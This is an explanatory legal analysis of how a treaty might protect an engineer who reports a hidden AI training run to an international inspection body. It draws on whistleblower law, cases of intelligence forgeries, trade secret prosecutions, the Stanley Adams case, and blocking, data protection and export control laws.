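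The engineer would probably win if the run was civilian. If it was military, the outcome would depend largely on what the logs contained besides evidence of the violation. Even a win might come late and change little. Guja waited five years for his judgment and got his job back, but the office dismissed him again. In 2018 the court found that the second dismissal also violated the convention. The convention does not bind the United States or China, and Russia ceased to be a party in 2022.

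### An engineer in foreign pay

In a variant of the case, State B's intelligence service recruited the engineer a year earlier, paid them a monthly fee and asked for evidence of undeclared runs. The engineer finds the same logs and, on the service's advice, sends them to the inspection body.

The logs are as authentic as before, and the public interest in them is the same. But the engineer would find it very hard to show good faith, having acted for personal gain and on behalf of a foreign government. The choice of channel looks like an attempt to disguise that work. The harm may also be greater, since someone who takes instructions from a foreign service for a year has probably given it other things. A heavy sentence would be easier to justify, and the engineer would very likely lose.

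Being paid after a disclosure would matter less than being directed before it. A public reward scheme offers everyone the same terms and lets people decide what to report, whereas a recruiter chooses the target and can ask for more. A treaty with a reward scheme should therefore base its test on whether anyone directed the reporter before the disclosure, not simply on whether the reporter received money.

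The Tshwane Principles, formally the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), would treat the paid engineer differently. They are not binding, though the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE (2013), welcomed them. Under Principle 38, motive is irrelevant unless the disclosure is knowingly untrue, but the person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information tended to show wrongdoing. The paid engineer could therefore claim protection for sending the logs, but not for passing unrelated secrets to State B. This approach protects a particular disclosure instead of judging the whole person, and the inspection body gets the evidence whatever the person's motive. But a foreign service could exploit it by using protected reports as cover for its agents.

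The principles also give officials more choice of channel. Officials may go to an independent oversight body, or to another body competent to investigate, without reporting internally first. An international inspectorate might qualify, although the text is mainly about domestic institutions. The conditions for public disclosure are stricter: the person must have tried those channels without success or had a good reason not to, must disclose only as much as is reasonably necessary, and must reasonably believe that the benefit outweighs the harm. Principle 41 then rules out criminal and civil proceedings as well as dismissal.

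The main gap for the engineer is that the Tshwane list of wrongdoing leaves out breaches of treaties in general. It includes crimes, corruption, violations of human rights and the laws of war, and dangers to public safety, so the engineer would have to present the hidden run as a public danger or an abuse of office. A treaty that borrowed the Tshwane wording would need to add its own violations to the list.

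### Curveball and the Niger papers

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. No such laboratories existed. The CIA had no access to Alwan, code-named Curveball, before the war. German intelligence passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The one American official who had seen him had doubts, and the Germans refused to vouch for the information or share their interview transcripts, according to the National Security Archive. American officers worked from German reports and translated them back into English. A Senate inquiry found that this caused misunderstandings, according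 to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, a US presidential commission's chapter on Iraq, found that virtually all American information on the mobile laboratories came from Alwan. Analysts trusted him because his story fitted what they already believed. Frequent briefings on the subject also made his claims seem confirmed, even when every report came from the same source. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003, unaware of serious doubts inside the intelligence agencies. Within days, UN inspectors visited a site that Alwan had described and found a wall where trucks were supposed to drive through, but the invasion of Iraq still began the next month.

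Withdrawing a false report also proved hard. Powell's speech used information from another source, whom American intelligence had officially labelled a fabricator almost a year earlier. The WMD Commission blamed this on the lack of a uniform rule for recalling such reports. By late 2003 a CIA analyst in Iraq had concluded that Curveball was unreliable, but the agency worried about how an admission would look to its leaders and the rest of the government, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that the CIA acknowledged the error only in May 2004.

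The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, handled another false claim about Iraq much better. In February 2003 the United States gave it papers that appeared to show Niger agreeing to sell uranium to Iraq. The IAEA compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, VOA reported. One letter dated 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On March 7 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic". The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) did not dispute this, and recorded that a foreign government had supplied the papers and that the United States had expressed concern about their veracity when it handed them over. A simple comparison exposed the forgery, but less than two weeks before the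 war, after leaders had already used the allegation to argue for it.

### The disputed documents on Iran

The IAEA faced a harder problem in 2005, when the United States showed it documents said to come from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents described work on explosives, uranium conversion and a missile warhead that together suggested a nuclear weapons program. Iran called them forgeries, but acknowledged that some of the people and organizations they named were real and that it had done some related work for other purposes.

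Unlike the Niger papers, these documents contained no error that proved them forged. The IAEA compared them with information from more than ten states, its own inspections, procurement records and interviews, and in 2011 it judged the information credible overall. Some remained sceptical, including the journalist Gareth Porter, who argued that the warhead drawings showed a design Iran had already abandoned, which suggested a forger with outdated knowledge. The agency also struggled to give Iran a fair chance to reply, because some states that supplied documents would not let it hand over copies. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear device before the end of 2003, and that it had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

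The assessment took a decade, which might be acceptable for establishing what a state did years earlier. An inspection body that suspects a training run is still in progress has far less time.

### Leaks forged with AI

AI makes it easier to forge convincing documents. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge documents meant to look like leaks and write scripts for audio clips. Some of this material appeared online, and some of the operation's false claims reached enough people that officials publicly denied them, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

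NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that forgery was a minority of the operators' work with AI, and that they also took credit for events they had not caused. So the case shows that states are using AI to forge leaks, but not that such leaks regularly fool experts. Refusals by AI models may not stop the practice, because in earlier cases described in Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, operators drafting forged material kept working with other tools.

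The Russians also set up a fake research center and hired local people, who apparently did honest work without knowing who employed them. A foreign service could deceive a treaty body in a similar way by leaving forged logs where an honest engineer will find them. The engineer would then pass them on in good faith and answer every question about motives truthfully.

### How a treaty body can check a report

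Inspectors would begin with provenance, the history of a document from its creation to its arrival. They would ask the engineer which system produced the logs, who else could use it and how the logs were copied. Original files are more useful than screenshots because they may retain technical traces of their origin. If the inspectors hold genuine records from the same laboratory, they can compare the two, as the IAEA did with Niger's letters. A good AI-generated forgery might pass that comparison, so they also need evidence that a forger could not easily control, such as electricity records from the grid operator or satellite images of heat from the data center.

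Corroboration works only if the sources are independent. If three governments pass on the engineer's logs, inspectors should count these as one source. Curveball's case also shows why inspectors should speak to the source directly. They can ask for checkable details that a real employee would know, such as which building lost power during the run. Questioning an anonymous reporter requires a two-way channel. The Tshwane Principles require bodies that receive reports to consider anonymous ones on their merits, protect the reporter's identity and tell the reporter how the investigation is going.

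Checking the evidence can expose the engineer. If the inspectors show State A the logs and ask for an explanation, State A might work out who had access to them. Asking about the whole facility's power use over two years would reveal less, but it would give State A less to respond to. Before taking any serious action, the inspectors would have to disclose enough for State A to contest the evidence, and they should discuss the risk with the engineer before they disclose it.

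A treaty can also limit what a single source's report may trigger. One plausible report could be enough for a written question to State A or a search of existing data. A demand to visit the site could require independent support, and a formal finding of violation could require evidence that the inspectors gathered themselves. As a related safeguard, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the treaty body's executive council stop a surprise inspection that one party demands of another. The council has 12 hours to do so, by a three-quarters vote, if it considers the request frivolous or abusive. Strict limits can cause delays that give a violator time to destroy evidence. An early request to preserve records would be reasonable, since it does little harm if the report is false.

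### Truth, good faith or reasonable belief

While the inspectors decide whether to believe the report, a court or treaty body may have to decide whether to protect the person who made it. Under a truth standard, the person is protected only if the report is correct. Under a good faith standard, protection depends on the person's honesty and often their motive. Under a reasonable belief standard, it depends on whether someone with the same information could sensibly have thought the report true.

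| Reporter | Truth | Good faith | Reasonable belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful, but wrong | Unprotected | Protected | Protected |
| Honest and careless, and wrong | Unprotected | Usually protected | Unprotected |
| Right, but acting from a grudge or for foreign pay | Protected | Often unprotected | Protected |
| Honest, but deceived by a forger | Unprotected | Protected | Protected if the person made sensible checks |
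| Planted source who knows the report is false | Unprotected | Unprotected if the lie comes to light | Unprotected if the lie comes to light |

A truth standard, which covers only reports that turn out to be true, gives governments the most protection against false accusations. But State A holds most of the evidence that could prove the engineer right, and could defeat the claim by withholding that evidence. The engineer would also have to take the risk of reporting before anyone had investigated, so careful people would be the most likely to stay silent.

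Requiring good faith is a problem because the term can mean either honest belief or pure motives. In a British case from 2004, *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre*, an employee reasonably believed her allegations against her manager but lost protection because she had made them out of personal antagonism. Parliament dropped good faith as a condition of protection in 2013 and instead let tribunals reduce compensation by up to 25% for bad faith. A test of motive also gives employers a reason to investigate the reporter's character instead of the allegation. It doesn't reliably exclude fabricators either, since they may think their cause is just. Rafid Alwan, the Iraqi source known as Curveball, admitted in 2011 that he had lied about biological weapons and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

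A reasonable belief standard fits the engineer's situation best, but it can push people to take greater risks. The more a court expects a reporter to verify, the more records the reporter must open and copy, which adds to the harm and the chance of discovery. A treaty could avoid this by requiring only checks the reporter could make with ordinary access at work. AI forgeries will also affect what counts as reasonable. An engineer who found logs on the laboratory's own storage has better grounds for belief than one who received them by email from a stranger.

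Existing texts set different standards for people who report. The UN Convention against Corruption refers to those who report "in good faith and on reasonable grounds". A draft treaty on superintelligence uses a good-faith standard, and the optional protocol to the UN torture convention protects people who give information to its monitors "whether true or false".

The burden of proof may matter as much as the wording. The Tshwane Principles place none on the reporter, so State A would have to show that the engineer lied or had no reasonable grounds. A planted source with a good cover story might stay protected for some time under that rule. The inspection body could limit the damage by refusing to make findings on uncorroborated reports, because protecting a source does not require anyone to accept the accusation.

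## Trade secrets and confidentiality contracts

Even if State A decides not to prosecute the engineer, the laboratory can sue. The laboratory owns the records of a purely civilian training run and hides them from competitors, and both trade secret law and the employment contract protect those records.

American trade secret law is in sections 1831 to 1839 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2023). Almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it. Most evidence of an AI treaty violation meets both conditions. Rivals could learn from training logs how long a run took and which methods failed, and from a chip inventory how much computing capacity the laboratory has. Anyone who obtains the model weights, the numbers that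 make up a trained model, can run the model without paying to train it. Internal messages often mix evidence of a violation with plans, prices and test results.

The amount of computation proves that the run exceeded the treaty's threshold, and it is also valuable to competitors. The engineer could reduce the legal risk by describing the run instead of sending the logs, since the fact that a declaration is incomplete has little commercial value on its own. But inspectors would find a description harder to check.

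### The American immunity

If State A were the United States, the engineer's lawyer would start with section 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016. It gives individuals, including contractors and consultants, immunity from criminal and civil liability for certain disclosures of trade secrets. The disclosure must be made "in confidence", which rules out a newspaper, to a "Federal, State, or local government official" or an attorney, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

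The list of recipients does not cover a direct report to the inspection body. "State" here means a U.S. state, not a foreign country, and an international inspector is not a local official. The omission looks deliberate, or at least habitual, because the earlier exception in the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* (2014) also named only American government bodies.

The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in "a lawsuit or other proceeding", and does not specify that the proceeding must be American. The engineer could argue that a confidential complaint to the inspection body opens such a proceeding, but the argument is weak. The subsection's heading refers to court filings, and in *Small v. United States* (2005) the Supreme Court read "any court" in a gun law to mean only American courts.

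The purpose requirement raises two more problems. Because of the word "solely", an engineer who holds a grudge or hopes for a reward could lose the immunity. A breach of the treaty also may not be a "violation of law" if Congress has passed no statute requiring laboratories to declare their runs. The engineer would reply that a ratified treaty already counts as law under the Constitution. The word "suspected" at least protects an engineer who turns out to be wrong.

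The immunity also covers only disclosure, and only under trade secret law. It is no defence to an Espionage Act charge or an export control prosecution, and it does not authorize "unlawful access" to material. The engineer, who came across the logs during ordinary work, is in a better position than someone who broke into a restricted folder to find them.

Going through a lawyer solves only part of the problem. The engineer can safely show the logs to a lawyer for advice on reporting, but if the lawyer forwards them to the inspection body, that is a new disclosure to a recipient not on the list. Even showing documents to a lawyer can lead to litigation. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the insurer Unum's suit against Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer, because the judge could not yet tell whether Loftus met the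 conditions for immunity. A lawyer may help most by writing a report that describes the violation and leaves out the trade secrets.

An American official is a better intermediary if the laboratory hid the run from its own government. The official may receive the logs under section 1833(b), and section 1833(a) exempts the otherwise lawful activity of government bodies, so the government could pass the logs to the inspectors. Disclosure can also be "indirect", which probably allows the engineer to reach the official through someone else. But in the invented case the government partly directs the laboratory and made the false declaration itself, so a federal official would be reporting on his or her own employer. A state attorney general or a member of Congress would be more independent, but neither has a duty to forward the logs abroad, and secrecy law might forbid it.

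Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer that does neither can still sue, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee it failed to inform.

### Economic espionage and the Ding case

Without the immunity, the engineer has to rely on the limits of the offences. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, carries up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An unpaid report to an inspection body does not fit this description well. The laboratory's civil claim is easier to make, because it requires only that the engineer disclosed a secret in breach of a duty of confidence, not that anyone benefited economically.

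Section 1831, which covers economic espionage, is more dangerous. It carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million, and it applies to anyone who knowingly takes, copies or sends a trade secret while "intending or knowing" that the offence will benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the benefit can be "reputational, strategic, or tactical" as well as economic.

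A foreign instrumentality is an organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. An inspection body with many member states probably falls outside this definition if no single government runs it, especially if the United States is a member and helps fund it. The guide quotes a Senate statement that the test is whether an organization's activities are, in practice, "foreign government directed". A prosecutor could reply that federal statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural, so joint control by several foreign governments might be enough. The prosecutor would have a stronger argument if State B hosted, funded and staffed the body. Its inspectors could also be foreign agents if State B had lent them from its ministries.

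But the body's status may not matter, because a prosecutor could argue, as under the Espionage Act, that evidence of a breach benefits the other treaty parties' governments.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, shows how much the government must prove about a defendant's state of mind. Starting in spring 2022, Ding copied internal documents about Google's AI supercomputers into a notes application, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He transferred 1,255 documents in about a year, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Meanwhile, he took a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another.

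Ding argued before trial that economic espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed and held that the secrets don't even have to reach a government, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, had already rejected the sponsorship requirement in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024). These rulings undercut the Justice Department's older guidance, which called for evidence of foreign sponsorship when the beneficiary was a company.

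In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On August 20 Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. At most, the judge said, Ding had formed a plan by late 2023 to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). By then the uploads had ended, and at a June hearing Chhabria had doubted that Ding's later plans could prove what he intended when he took the files. Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced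 to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). By October he was appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The ruling would help an engineer who copied the logs as a precaution and had not yet decided what to do with them. It would help much less once the engineer had sent them, because section 1831 also covers sending a trade secret, and by then the engineer would know who will benefit. Ding wanted to enrich himself, and prosecutors could not show that he meant to help a government. An engineer who knowingly gives foreign governments something useful, even without seeking personal gain, fits the text of the espionage offence better than Ding did. Prosecutors may well hesitate to bring such a case, but the engineer would be relying on their restraint. Leaving the country first would not help an American citizen or permanent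 resident, because the chapter applies to their conduct abroad.

### Europe's exception for revealing wrongdoing

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects the same kind of information but has a much wider exception. Under Article 5(b), courts must reject a company's claim against someone who acquired, used or disclosed a secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity and acted to protect the general public interest. The article does not limit who may receive the information, so a report to a foreign regulator or treaty body can qualify.

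The exception became broader as it went through the legislature. The European Commission's 2013 proposal required the disclosure to be necessary and covered only misconduct by the company bringing the claim. The final text has neither limit. The engineer could therefore rely on the exception even if the laboratory had done nothing wrong and State A alone had falsified the declaration. The word "misconduct" also makes it less important whether the treaty has the force of domestic law.

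Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive blocks only the directive's civil remedies and leaves criminal law to the member states. Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019 also protects against prosecution, because a disclosure covered by its section 5 exception does not breach the act's basic prohibition, and the criminal offence in section 23 requires such a breach. This protection matters for cross-border reports because section 23 raises the maximum sentence from three years to five if the person disclosing the secret knows that someone will use it abroad.

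The German version also replaces the directive's test of purpose with a requirement that the disclosure be suitable to protect the general public interest, whatever the person's reasons. An engineer could pass this test despite having a grudge, but might fail it, even with honest motives, by sending the logs to an office with no power to act on them. Courts may also consider whether a less harmful channel was available, so the recipient can matter even without a list. The EU's later Whistleblower Directive is stricter about where a report should go.

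### Stanley Adams and Hoffmann-La Roche

The closest case to the engineer's is that of Stanley Adams, a Maltese executive at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in Basel. On February 25, 1973, Adams wrote to the European Commission, which enforced competition law in the European Economic Community. According to *The Price of Whistle blowing* (Fabri, 2012), he accused Roche of breaking the Community's competition rules in selling vitamins, sought no reward and asked the Commission to keep his name out of the matter. He then supplied internal documents that helped the Commission show that Roche gave customers rebates for buying all or most of their vitamins from it, which shut out competitors.

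Adams left Roche later that year and moved to Italy. In October 1974 Commission officials gave Roche copies of some of the documents, which led the company to identify Adams as the main suspect. Roche's lawyer warned the Commission that its informant could face criminal proceedings in Switzerland. The officials thought this was a bluff, and none of them tried to find Adams. On December 31 Swiss police arrested him as he entered the country for a holiday. His wife killed herself while he was in custody. In February 1975 a Commission official confirmed to Roche's lawyer that Adams was the source.

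Adams spent almost 12 weeks in custody before his release on a surety of 25,000 francs. On July 1, 1976, a Basel court convicted him in his absence of economic espionage and betraying trade secrets, according to Donnez (1980), in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee*, a European Parliament study of the case. He received a suspended one-year sentence and forfeited the surety. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had fined Roche for the practices he reported. The European Court of Justice largely upheld that decision in 1979 but cut the fine by a third. Roche at first objected to the use of its stolen documents, but it dropped the objection and filed them itself. The court therefore never decided whether a regulator may use evidence that a source obtained by breaking another country's law.

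The espionage conviction rested on Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code of 1937 (*Wirtschaftlicher Nachrichtendienst*), which is still in force. The article punishes anyone who makes a manufacturing or business secret available to a foreign official body, a foreign organization, a private foreign company or their agents. A separate provision, Article 271, restricts evidence-gathering for foreign states on Swiss soil. Donnez traces Article 273 to emergency decrees of 1914 and 1935 and to German attempts to find German citizens' Swiss bank accounts.

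Swiss courts have read the article broadly. In a ruling summarized in datenrecht.ch's *BGE 98 IV 209*, the Federal Court held that prosecutors need not show direct harm to the state, because spying on a company based in Switzerland indirectly harms the country. Another ruling, summarized in datenrecht.ch's *BGE 101 IV 312*, extended protection to secrets about breaches of contract. An engineer in a Swiss laboratory who sent the logs to an inspection body abroad would probably commit the offence.

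The 1972 free trade agreement between Switzerland and the Community supported Adams's case. Article 23 described abuse of a dominant market position as incompatible with the agreement's proper functioning. Article 22 required both parties to refrain from measures that could jeopardize the agreement's aims, and Article 27 required them to give a joint committee all relevant information about such abuses. On this basis, Roche had no legitimate interest in hiding the practices, and Switzerland could not treat their disclosure as an attack on the state.

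The Federal Court dismissed Adams's final appeal in 1978. Donnez complained that the Swiss courts had ignored the agreement, but the headnote in datenrecht.ch's *BGE 104 IV 175* lists, among the points the court decided, whether the secret deserved protection. The court read Article 23 as addressing the two treaty parties, which could take action against such practices, and not as a ban that bound companies. Treaties are part of Swiss law without a further statute, so the obstacle was the clause's wording. The engineer would face the same obstacle under a clause that imposed only a duty to declare.

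Individuals could not use the agreement's own procedures either. In *Adams v Commission*, Case 53/84, the European Court of Justice held that the decision whether to take a matter to the joint committee was essentially political, and that an individual could not challenge it. Donnez proposed adding a note to the agreement stating that the Swiss secrecy offences do not apply to acts intended to help enforce it. The same note in an AI treaty would solve much of the engineer's problem if it also covered civil claims. Donnez also observed that the Swiss government could have declined to let the prosecution go ahead, so officials as well as judges chose to put secrecy first.

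Adams won a separate case against the Commission. In Case 145/83, decided on November 7, 1985, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission owed him a duty of confidentiality and had breached it by giving Roche documents that identified him. The court also held that the Commission should have tried to warn him about the danger of prosecution. But it halved his damages for contributory negligence because he had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him, had not kept in touch, and had gone back to Switzerland without asking whether it was safe. The Commission had already made him a voluntary payment of £25,000 in 1980, according to Hansard (1984).

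Fabri calls the reduction outrageous because an informant has no right to follow a confidential investigation and has good reason to limit contact. The court's criticism about the documents has some merit, since Adams knew better than the officials which pages could identify him. Its criticism of the holiday is harder to accept, because the officials had heard a specific warning and he had not. A treaty body should ask the engineer at the start which records could reveal the source. It can also send warnings through the two-way channel it needs for questions. It may be less exposed to damages claims than the Commission was, since international organizations usually have immunity from suit in national courts.

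### When a confidentiality contract is void

A confidentiality clause can cover information that is not a trade secret, and a non-disparagement clause can forbid criticism based on public facts. But English judges have held since the 19th century that a duty of confidence cannot be used to hide serious wrongdoing. In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967), Lord Denning added that the disclosure must be to someone with a proper interest in receiving it. An inspection body seems to have such an interest, though no leading case decides the point. British statute also voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a disclosure, but only if the disclosure is of a kind the statute protects.

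American courts weigh the public interest in enforcing a contract against the interest in exposing wrongdoing. The amount an employee takes matters a great deal. Mary Cafasso, an employee of the defence contractor General Dynamics, copied almost 11 gigabytes of data while preparing a fraud claim on the government's behalf. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the company's contract claim against her because she had not justified taking so much. The engineer, who copied only the records of one run, would have a better argument than Cafasso did.

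Some rules protect reports to a particular agency. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss them without the legal department's approval, though it knew of no one the wording had silenced. The SEC has also applied the rule to privately held companies, which matters because some leading AI laboratories have been private. But a hidden training run is a securities matter only if the laboratory misled investors about it, and the rule covers communication with the SEC, not with foreign inspectors.

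OpenAI's exit agreements show how such contracts can discourage people in AI companies from speaking out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company and could not acknowledge that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Within days of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

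That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting. If the account is accurate, those terms were very probably unenforceable against someone reporting to the SEC. They could still have deterred reporting, since an employee who cannot afford a lawsuit may obey them anyway.

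Companies often add an exception to their confidentiality contracts for reports to government agencies. Unless the exception mentions foreign or international bodies, an employee who reports to one would still be in breach. A laboratory could fix this without waiting for a new treaty or statute by naming the treaty's inspection body in its contracts as a permitted recipient and promising not to sue over confidential reports to it.

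## Laws that forbid sending evidence abroad

A laboratory can promise not to sue an engineer who sends evidence abroad, but it cannot waive the laws that punish sending it. These laws can apply even to records that are neither state secrets nor trade secrets. Blocking statutes forbid people to give evidence or data to foreign authorities without the home state's permission. Data protection laws restrict the export of information about people, and export controls restrict the export of technology. The drafters of all these laws were thinking of foreign courts, regulators and rival powers, rather than employees who contact a treaty body on their own initiative.

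When these laws allow a transfer, the state usually has to approve it. An engineer who asked State A for approval would therefore tell the violator what he or she had found.

### France and Switzerland

France passed its blocking statute in 1968 to keep shipping companies' records from American investigators, and in 1980 extended it to economic and technical information in general. Debevoise's *French Blocking Statute* (2022) summarizes the law's two bans. The first covers disclosures that would harm France's sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public policy. The second forbids anyone to request, search for or disclose commercial information for use in foreign judicial or administrative proceedings. An individual faces up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and a company faces a fine of up to €90,000.

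Both bans bind individuals and cover spoken disclosures. It is less clear whether they cover disclosures to a treaty body. The first refers to "foreign public authorities", which fits State B's ministries but is an odd description of an inspectorate that France helped create. The second's reach depends on whether an international inspection is a "foreign" proceeding. Both bans also make an exception for treaties, but this would probably help the engineer only if the AI treaty invited individuals to report.

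A February 2022 decree requires companies that receive requests from foreign authorities to submit them to SISSE, an economic security office in France's economy ministry, according to Jones Day's *France Adopts a New Decree* (2022). The office advises within a month on whether France's blocking statute applies. An engineer who writes to the inspectors before they ask for anything has no foreign request to submit.

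Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who does a public official's work for a foreign state on Swiss territory without authority. A federal department can grant permission. The maximum sentence is normally three years in prison, and serious cases carry at least one year, according to the translation in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937*. This offence is separate from the one in the Adams case. According to Mondaq, it comes from the "Spy Act" of 1935, which Switzerland passed after Nazi agents abducted the journalist Berthold Jacob from Basel. Jacob had exposed Germany's secret rearmament.

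The article binds individuals and covers activities for a foreign "organisation", which may include a treaty body. The engineer's better argument is that forwarding records found by chance is not an official's job. That argument is weaker if the inspectors reply with a list of further records to collect, because gathering evidence on request looks much more like official work. On November 1, 2021, the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a wealth manager who had given client files to the US Justice Department. It held that people may hand over documents they are free to dispose of, but details identifying third parties must go through official channels.

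### China

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent authorities, which the article does not name. In serious cases, fines reach 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), or 500,000 yuan for the staff directly responsible. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, from the same year, applies the same ban to personal information. That article binds only "handlers", meaning those who decide why and how to process the information, but an engineer who sends out a staff list on their own initiative could well become one.

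Read literally, neither article covers an international inspectorate, because it does not enforce any one state's law. That reading may give a whistleblower little protection, because Chinese officials would interpret the text. Other rules also require a security assessment before "important data" leaves the country, no matter who receives it, and the state secrets law applies separately.

In April 2026 China added two decrees, which Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes as mostly organizing and selectively expanding tools developed since 2020. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), Decree 835 targets foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or those of its citizens and organizations. China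 Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026) lists injunctions against enforcement, a "malicious entity list" and civil remedies among the decree's tools. The decree fits an order from State B to a Chinese laboratory better than it fits an unsolicited report, and its definition refers to actions by a foreign country, not by an international body.

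Decree 834 could matter more to people who look for hidden data centers. It restricts supply chain investigations inside China, according to Regfollower, and tracing chip deliveries is one way to find an undeclared facility.

### The European Union

Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an order from a non-EU court or authority to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement. The article covers orders to a "controller or processor" (European Data Protection Board, *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR*, 2025). A controller decides why and how to use the data. An employee who takes a staff list for a purpose the employer never approved generally becomes a controller, and so could be personally liable.

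Article 48 mentions only the authorities of non-EU countries. But the regulation's general rules on transfers also cover international organizations, so the engineer would need another legal ground for sending names to the inspection body. Article 49 offers several, including important reasons of public interest and the pursuit of legal claims. EU or national law must recognize the public interest. Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* says that a foreign request is not enough in itself, but that an international agreement can supply both a legal basis and a ground for the transfer. An AI treaty that required the inspection body to collect the names of people involved in a violation would therefore help the engineer considerably. The fine for sending names without such a ground can in theory reach €20 million.

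### American export controls

Under *§ 734.13 Export*, a rule of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a "deemed export". An oral briefing or site visit can be enough for a deemed export, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

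The statute's text on CustomsMobile includes international organizations in its definition of a foreign person, so it does not matter here whether a treaty body is a foreign authority. The separate rules on arms exports, which would apply if the hidden run produced a weapon system, also include them in their definition. The controls bind individuals, and a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. But many exports need no licence, depending on how BIS classifies the item, where it is going and who will use it.

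In January 2025 BIS created an export-control classification for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. It stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and removed the classification on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No general classification for weights replaced it, so sending them to an inspection body in a friendly country may now require no export licence.

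The government can still restrict a particular model overnight. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, and one of its customers sued. Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks later the department eased the controls and Anthropic restored global access to Fable. The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it, and an engineer could easily be unaware of such an order, which would make a wilful violation harder to prove.

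Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone a model's weights is probably a release of technology, but letting them question the model probably is not, because they never see how it is built. If that is right, inspectors could test a suspicious model without a licence even where they could not take a copy.

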